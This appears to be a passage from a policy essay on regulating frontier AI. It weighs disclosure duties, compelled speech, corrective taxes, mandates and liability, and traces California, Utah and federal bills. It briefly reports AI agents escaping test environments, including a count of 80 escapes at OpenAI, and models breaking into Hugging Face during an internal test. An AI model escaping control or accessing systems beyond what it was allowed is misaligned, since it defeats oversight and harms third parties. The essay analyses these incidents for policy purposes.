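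Still, the share-price evidence suggests that investors can put pressure on companies even when customers don't. Investors could do this because the inventory gave them figures in pounds of chemical for each plant and year. Frontier developers publish long prose documents with different thresholds, while incident reports remain secret. A comparable measure might be escapes per thousand agent test runs, under a common definition. OpenAI's count of 80 has no such denominator, so nobody can tell whether its testing was unusually careless, unusually extensive or unusually good at detecting escapes.

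Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles long seemed to be even stronger evidence. From January 1998, restaurants in the county had to display a grade, usually A, B or C. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Customers also responded to the grades, which fits the account by Fung and his co-authors.

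*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader 2019) re-examined the finding that restaurant grades reduced illness, using better hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. It found that the state's largest salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, and that illness fell as the outbreak passed. The original method also showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. The health effect therefore does not hold up, although the grades may still have influenced where people ate. Since even such a clear and visible label has no proven effect on illness, a 60-page safety framework should not be presumed to prevent disasters.

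New York City's law on hiring algorithms is closer to AI regulation. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to publish the results of a bias audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job seeker would. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

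The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no covered tool, and the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers could decide for themselves whether their tools did, and outsiders could not tell whether an employer that disclosed nothing was breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance". This is less of a problem for SB 53's duty to publish a framework, because computation and revenue determine which developers it covers. But its duty to report incidents has the same weakness, since the developer decides whether a deception has materially increased catastrophic risk.

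Voluntary disclosure hasn't filled the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers from 0 to 100 on what they reveal about their models, how they build them and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average had fallen to about 40, from 58 the year before. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, because the researchers made some indicators harder and changed the list of companies. Differences between companies in the same year are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can reveal far more than most of its competitors do, though not that its models are safer.

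These studies support a fairly narrow case for information duties. Disclosure has worked best when it produces comparable figures that someone with power over the company already wants. Incident reports could meet that standard if they were based on observable events and went to officials who could investigate. Published frameworks are further from meeting it, although they may help courts and employees hold a developer to its commitments.

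### The compelled-speech objection

In the United States, courts can also strike down a duty to disclose. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been lenient towards rules that require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services. Such a rule must reasonably serve a legitimate interest and must not be unduly burdensome. If a court decides that the state is compelling an opinion on a controversial subject, it may apply strict scrutiny instead. The state must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages.

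A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state views on contested political subjects. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

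Weeks earlier, the Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view of a state law on children's online safety. The law required companies to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court ruled against this duty even though the reports were confidential. The decision is awkward for supporters of SB 53, which also requires companies to assess risks and pass summaries to the state.

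Challenges to California's climate disclosure laws have had mixed results. SB 253 requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. A district judge declined to block either law in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. The court gave no reasons and its order was not a final ruling, but the outcome is consistent with the idea that requirements to disclose figures are more likely to survive legal challenge than requirements to describe risks.

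AI developers have begun to use the argument too. In December 2025 xAI challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to post information about the data they use to train generative models, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. President Trump's executive order of the same month directed federal officials to identify state laws whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the order as aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

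Some of SB 53's duties are more vulnerable than others to a challenge as compelled speech. The date and basic facts of an escape resemble the factual statements that courts usually allow governments to require, and they concern the company's own operations. A framework explaining which risks a developer considers catastrophic, and how much of each it will tolerate, comes closer to opinion. California can answer that the subject is product safety, not politics, and that the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds. That freedom weakens the framework as a safety standard but makes the requirement easier to defend in court. A legislature worried about such challenges would do best to require events, dates, test results and counts, which are also easiest for investigators and investors to use.

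## What economic theory says about choosing an instrument

Economists usually compare policy instruments by the total cost that remains after companies have responded, meaning the harm to outsiders plus whatever companies spend or give up to reduce it. Whether a mandate, a levy or an information duty does best by this measure depends on how steeply harm rises, who can pay for it and what officials know, and frontier AI is a difficult case in all three respects.

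### Charging for expected harm

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, makes a company pay for the expected harm that its activity adds for other people. For a single risky act, the formula is

tax = added probability of harm × size of the harm to others

If a training run adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm, a tax equal to the expected harm is 0.00001 × $1 trillion, or $10 million. These figures are invented. A developer that expects to earn $50 million from the run will pay the tax and go ahead, while one that expects to earn $5 million will cancel, as it should, because the expected harm to other people exceeds its earnings. As with the charge on risky tests in the Hugging Face example, a developer can lower its bill by reducing the risk, but only if officials verify the improvement. If they charge every run the same amount, the tax affects only how many runs take place.

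The right tax is hard to set because the probability of harm is uncertain. If the probability of a $1 trillion harm could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000, the right tax could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. If the harm could also be as large as $10 trillion, the top of the range is $1 billion.

Officials need to estimate the expected harm to justify a mandate, just as they do to set a tax. Suppose a safeguard costing $20 million would remove the risk entirely. Requiring it makes sense only if the expected harm exceeds $20 million. Ignorance about the size of a risk is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer a mandate to a tax.

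Economic theory gives a reason to tax harms that officials can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the case is strongest for carefully designed taxes on specific harms, alongside other regulation.

### Prices against quantities

If officials knew every cost and benefit, a tax and a mandate could produce the same result. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares how well the two work when officials must act before they know what compliance will cost. Its conclusion is still the standard starting point for choosing between them.

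In his model, officials want a company to supply some good, which here could be precautions against accidents. They can order a fixed quantity, or set a price per unit and let the company decide how much to supply. (A tax on each missing unit of precaution has the same effect as a price.) The company learns its true costs. Under a price, it supplies more when precautions turn out to be cheap and less when they turn out to be expensive. Under an order, it supplies the same amount whatever the cost. The advantage of the price is

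Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

- Δ is the expected net benefit of using a price minus that of ordering a quantity, so a positive Δ favours the price.
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost around officials' estimate, where marginal cost means the cost of one more unit of precaution.
- C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the company takes more precautions. It is positive.
- B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. It is negative, because each further unit prevents less harm than the one before.

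For example, if σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, marginal cost typically differs from the estimate by 2, the square root of σ². If it is 2 higher than expected, a company facing a price takes one unit less of precaution. This adjustment is worth 1 on average, but it also moves precaution away from the target, which causes a loss half the size of B″. If B″ = −1, the loss is 0.5 and Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which favours the price. If B″ = −6, the loss is 3 and Δ is 1 − 3 = −2, which favours the fixed quantity.

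If harm from AI rises steeply past some level of capability, officials should require safeguards rather than rely on a price to bring them about. Suppose models give would-be makers of biological weapons only trivial help below that level and decisive help above it. A small shortfall in precaution near that level could be disastrous. Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price for flights might bring too few. By contrast, a data centre's carbon emissions do roughly the same damage per tonne over a wide range, which favours a tax.

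Nobody knows whether frontier AI has a threshold beyond which harm rises sharply, or where it would be. Weitzman thought that uncertainty about the shapes of the cost and benefit curves would often favour setting quantities over setting prices, because a badly chosen price can be disastrous in more circumstances than a badly chosen quantity.

The number of companies also matters. If many companies have unrelated costs, their deviations partly cancel out, and under a price, the companies that can do the work cheaply do more of it. The table applies Weitzman's extension for several producers to the case where B″ = −6.

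| Companies | Correlation between their costs | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| One | Not applicable | −2 |
| Nine | 0 | +0.7 |
| Nine | 0.8 | −1.5 |

Frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so the last row is probably the most realistic. The usual argument that a tax reduces harm at the lowest cost is therefore weaker here than in an industry with thousands of different factories.

Tradable permits are a compromise in which officials fix the total and companies buy and sell shares of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a system to make AI more efficient, and also discusses taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions and on the number of computing operations. Trading works well for carbon because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but it works badly for catastrophic risk because extra caution at one laboratory can't make up for a dangerous model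 at another.

### Where Weitzman's assumptions fail

The model assumes that officials can observe how much of the good a company supplies, but there is no accepted unit of AI safety. Weitzman recognised this kind of problem in open-pit mining, where officials could hardly measure the pollution seeping into the ground but could easily check whether a mine had installed a particular technology. By the same reasoning, a legislature that cannot measure a model's safety can still require developers to isolate and monitor their tests.

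The formula also leaves out uncertainty about benefits, because that uncertainty affects a price and a quantity equally. For AI, uncertainty about the harm that precautions would prevent is probably much larger than uncertainty about their cost, so Weitzman's result helps with the smaller problem. The result also relies on an approximation that holds only if errors in marginal cost are fairly small, which is doubtful for safety methods that nobody has invented yet.

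Another assumption is that costs and benefits vary independently. The most capable models may be both the hardest to make safe and the most dangerous. A price would then lead developers to take fewer precautions where they are most valuable. In the example with B″ = −1, a covariance of 2 between marginal costs and marginal benefits would lower Δ from +0.5 to −0.5.

Weitzman first considered a single authority, but frontier developers answer to several. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), he found that the original rule still holds when jurisdictions respond to one another, as long as their uncertainties are independent. But each jurisdiction counts only its own benefits when it applies the rule. If a state would suffer only a tenth of the harm in the steep example, its B″ is −0.6 and its Δ is +0.7, so it would choose a tax even though a fixed limit would be better for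 all jurisdictions together.

### Paying after the harm

A government can also wait until something goes wrong and make the company compensate the victims. Under this approach, called liability, officials do not have to estimate the risk in advance. The company makes its own estimate, and it usually knows its product best.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that should decide between liability and regulation: what the company and regulators each know about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anybody would sue, and how much each system costs to run. In Shavell's analysis, officials' ignorance of the risk favours liability, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to regulate. The case for regulation is strongest when a company might be unable to pay or might never be sued.

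He expressed this formally in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the working-paper version, a company that causes an accident expects to pay q × min(h, y), where h is the harm, y is the company's assets and q is the probability that somebody sues. If the harm is $1 trillion, the company has $100 billion and the probability that somebody sues is 50%, it expects to pay $50 billion, a twentieth of the harm. For the training run in the earlier example, the threat of liability would have the same effect as a $500,000 tax, when the right tax is $10 million.

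Regulation has a different weakness in the model. Officials know the average harm companies might do but not the harm each one might do, so they set one standard for all. That standard suits a company of average risk, but it makes safer companies spend too much on safety and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability if companies have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or pose similar enough risks.

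The case for regulation fits frontier AI fairly well when the potential harm is catastrophic. The harm could exceed any developer's assets, and there are so few developers that officials could examine each one instead of relying on an average. Liability looks better for smaller accidents. Any large developer could have paid for the damage to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face first had to find out whose models had broken in, and q would have been zero if it never had.

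Shavell's main conclusion is that using both liability and regulation is often best. Companies with above-average risks then do more than the standard requires because they fear being sued. Officials can therefore set a lower standard than they would without liability, which spares safer companies some unnecessary expense. An early version of California's SB 813 would have lost this advantage by giving certified developers immunity from suits. But if liability is weak enough, adding it to regulation changes nothing, as may well be the case for trillion-dollar harms.

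Shavell also considered cases where officials know more about a risk than companies do. Companies that underestimate a risk will take too little care under liability, and a mandate can correct this. An intelligence agency might know, for example, that a foreign government is preparing to steal a model's weights.

Compulsory insurance is one way to cover harm that a company can't afford to pay for. In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, the Institute for Law & AI recommends it for certain AI applications. It also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that a company pays whether or not it was careless, and wider use of punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. Punitive damages are added to compensation for the victim's loss. Because a court can't collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, it can instead award them for a lesser accident that might have become one.

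An insurance premium that rises with risk acts partly like a corrective tax. At a 1-in-100,000 risk, $100 billion of cover for the training run would cost about $1 million before the insurer's expenses and profit. This cover would still leave 90% of the possible harm uninsured, and the insurer has no better data on the probability than the government. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that some major insurers have instead tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

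### Models built for AI

Economists have begun to compare instruments in models designed for AI. The results differ, mostly because the models make different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is dangerous.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied when different sectors of an economy should adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have many harmful uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. People become more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster, however many sectors are using it. Companies bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too soon.

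In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, adoption of the new one should take about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the possible damage grows with the technology, while most of the benefits are so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

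A tax on using the technology can correct the timing. For each sector, it should be

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. δ is the damage to society and γ is the company's own share of it, both in proportion to Q, the quality of the technology. The denominator is the discount rate ρ minus the technology's growth rate g. With the numbers in the slower-growth example and Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative relation between δ and γ, a sector would initially pay about 21% of its output if the damage were twice that output, and about 99% if the damage were five times that output.

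Setting a separate tax rate for every sector takes more information than most governments have. A single rate works if the sectors that do the most damage to society also suffer the most themselves, because they will adopt the technology last anyway. It fails if a sector profits from the harm it does, as a social media company might from disinformation. A uniform tax can delay such a company's adoption but can't make it adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the most harmful uses, while leaving the rest unrestricted, can do better than no regulation. They find that, in general, combining a ban with a uniform tax works better than either one alone.

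The model covers companies that use AI, not those that develop it, and it gives every dollar of expected loss the same weight, even when the loss is catastrophic. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves call for caution, noting that faster adoption might be best if rules could prevent misuse directly.

In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider a single developer deciding how many people may use a new model. They assume that the developer is at least as optimistic about the risks as society is, and that officials can't observe its beliefs. A limited release in the first period may reveal how harmful the model is. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the model.

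If everybody held the same beliefs, making the developer pay for actual harm would work perfectly. This kind of liability fails when the developer is too optimistic. In the earlier illustration, a developer that put the risk at one in ten million would expect to pay $100,000 in damages from the training run, although officials expected $10 million in harm. A tax based on officials' estimate is better, but it still gives developers with different beliefs different incentives to test. Officials can't solve this by asking developers what they believe, because the ideal tax is lower for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

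The solution in the economic model is a two-stage mandate. Officials first allow full release or limit the number of users, then use what they learn to approve or withdraw the AI model. The limit works because every type of developer would like to release to at least that many people. This also holds when a developer can't pay for large harms. Some companies already do something close to this. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

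The advantage Guerreiro and colleagues find for the mandate is over taxes that charge the same rate per user. They acknowledge that a tax confiscating a developer's revenue whenever the developer exceeded the limit would achieve the same result, though such a tax would in effect be a mandate. They also judge every outcome by society's beliefs, so if officials rather than developers are wrong, the mandate enforces the officials' mistake. Harm in the model comes only from public use, but the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, so a limit on users would not have stopped it.

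Small changes in the assumptions can change the recommendation. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) modelled a choice between two competing technologies and found that liability outperforms restrictions imposed in advance in many scenarios. None of these models can settle the choice for frontier AI, but liability looks good if developers are well informed and can pay damages, while testing and approval look better if developers are overconfident or could not pay.

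### What information is worth

When officials know neither the right tax nor the right rule, the best first step may be to gather more information. They can in principle calculate the value of that information as how much better their decision would be, on average, with it than without it.

Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits, with a 20% chance of also causing $100 billion in harm. Releasing it is worth $10 billion − 0.2 × $100 billion, or −$10 billion on average, so officials should block it. A perfect test for danger would let them allow the release in the 80% of cases where the model was safe, for an average gain of $8 billion, so the test is worth up to that amount.

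A worse test may be worth nothing. If it missed half of all dangerous models, releasing those that passed would gain $8 billion from safe models and lose $9 billion from dangerous ones. Officials should therefore still block even models that pass, and the money spent on testing would be wasted. If the test missed only a quarter of dangerous models, it would be worth $3.5 billion. A legal duty to test or report is therefore valuable only if the results are reliable enough to change someone's decision.

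Waiting for the results can also reduce the benefits. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 20%, releasing the model at once would be worth $5 billion on average, and releasing it after a perfect test $9.5 billion. Testing would then be a mistake if the delay destroyed more than about 47% of the benefits. At 20%, testing would be worthwhile as long as the delay left some of the benefits, because the alternative was not to release the model. People who disagree about how long to wait may do so because they estimate the risk differently.

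They may also disagree about whether people learn anything by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 8%. But if people discover the dangers mainly by using AI, they would learn little during a pause. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the only appropriate way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn". They also cite work by Gans showing that learning through use can justify faster adoption, provided that adoption is reversible.

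Critics of early regulation apply the argument about learning to the government. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials impose a solution before they understand the problem or have established that there is one. He fears that hasty rules could put the United States at a disadvantage in developing advanced AI. This is a good argument against detailed rules and high taxes based on guesses, but a weaker one against a duty to report incidents, which delays no release and helps officials understand the problem.

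But reports arrive only after something has happened, which is too late if the mistake is permanent. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a trial has no value if the release can't be reversed. Officials then have to permit or forbid the release based on the evidence they already have.

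## How legislatures have chosen since 2023

Doern and Wilson predicted that governments move from less coercive to more coercive instruments. They assumed that persuasion meets the least resistance, so politicians try it first and use more force only if it fails. American AI policy seems to fit this prediction only in part. It moved from voluntary promises in 2023 to compulsory audits in 2026, but legislators also proposed strict duties early on, and governments sometimes returned to less coercive instruments.

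### The American sequence

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, protect their weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these promises. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

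| Date | Measure | Strongest duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | None, only promises | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Report large training runs and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
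| March 2026 | New York RAISE Act, final form | Similar duties, plus registration and a fee | In force from January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
| June to December 2026 | Federal bills | Audits, emergency orders or licences | None enacted |

The three state laws become gradually more demanding, as the hypothesis predicts. But they come from three different governments, so Illinois going further than California does not show that either state has escalated. California's legislature passed its stricter bill first. New York dropped a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models before its law was final. Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act was not specifically about frontier models, replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original Act, but no court had ruled, according to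 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The dangers also became more apparent over these years, which would produce the same upward trend even if politicians had no preference for gentle instruments. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a marked change in the Washington debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Some legislators then skipped the intermediate steps. Crowell & Moring reported that in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Sanders's separate proposal to take half of large AI companies' equity comes close to public ownership, the most coercive category on Doern and Phidd's scale.

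The hypothesis therefore fits the laws American governments have enacted better than the bills their legislators have proposed. It also does little to explain why the stricter bills failed.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 has no such prohibition.

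| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down fully | No comparable duty |
| Before release | Test for critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it | Publish a transparency report |
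| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the emergency office |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

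The maximum penalties in SB 1047 applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, they would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident more broadly. A model acting autonomously without a user's request could count even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. One could at least have argued that the Hugging Face breach met that definition.

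In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. He objected that the bill targeted only the largest models, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing. The scholars he then consulted recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party verification. SB 53 adopted all of these except third-party verification. An earlier version of the bill included audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before passage.

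The main change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was that California demanded less of developers. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and also pays little attention to where a model is used, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047's coverage does not explain the change. The lack of evidence is a better reason, since a government that doesn't know which precautions work can sensibly ask for information first.

Industry opposition probably mattered too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such risks. Wiener had already weakened the bill in August 2024 by removing a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, and it endorsed SB 53 the following year. SB 53, the final law, was much closer than SB 1047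 to what the companies were already doing, though none of this proves that they wrote it.

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration responded to state laws by seeking federal preemption, which would displace state law with federal law. A federal rule can be a ceiling, which prevents states from going further, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws.

The first attempt to preempt state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That November, Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, sought to use the annual defence bill instead, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). This also failed, and by March 2026 Republican leaders were hoping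 to attach preemption to bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. An executive order can still influence legislators who fear a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

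The White House's opposition extended even to Utah's HB 286, proposed by State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google. The bill covered developers of models above 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue of at least $500 million would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably use. Developers would have had to report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. Apart from the child protection plan, the bill would have required little more than California's law does.

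On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia, who won a primary for a Senate seat in June, plans to reintroduce it next session.

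Doern and Phidd's scale does not easily explain this episode. The bill was among the least coercive ways to regulate frontier AI by law, and it came from the president's own party. The White House seems to have objected mainly to a state making the rules, although *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) also described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements from any source.

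### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal began as a compromise over preemption. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people used the models.

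The draft's transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft did not let officials veto a release. IAPP's *A view from DC* stressed that the draft relied on private audits after training.

Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to its preemption. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also reported that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft as a basis for talks. Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption made it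 worse than no law.

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because as many as eight committees could otherwise have claimed jurisdiction over it, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The new version had three tiers, each of which also carried the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

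| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework, register, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
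| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment |

Unlike the revenue thresholds in state law, the spending test covers a company that is building powerful models but has few customers. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If training became ten times cheaper, a company could do development that costs $1 billion today for $100 million and avoid the second tier.

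The verification organisations would have a more demanding job than the auditors in Illinois, because they would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. "Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be permissive. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion.

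The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would cover an escape like OpenAI's if the model passed the compute threshold. Unlike the June draft, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and a developer that violated it could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

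Preemption became narrower but lost its expiry date. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that they would survive. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors.

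The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum, noted that the bill, as drafted, did not tie preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency sections as compelled speech, the bill would still bar states from acting in those areas, and no federal rule would replace the state rules.

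Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the midterm elections on 3 November changed his bargaining position. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that narrowed preemption to state laws less protective than the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it also widens incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

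By 4 December, the revised bill had two stronger rivals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan House draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release any advanced model. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

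None of them is certain to become law. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote for it. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Supporters would then need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

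### One national rule or many

The industry argues for a single national rule because a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state that regulates training affects customers in every other state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that differing state definitions create uncertainty and that small businesses suffer most. He cites online safety laws that require age verification but restrict the personal information needed for it. In its March 2026 framework, the administration called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

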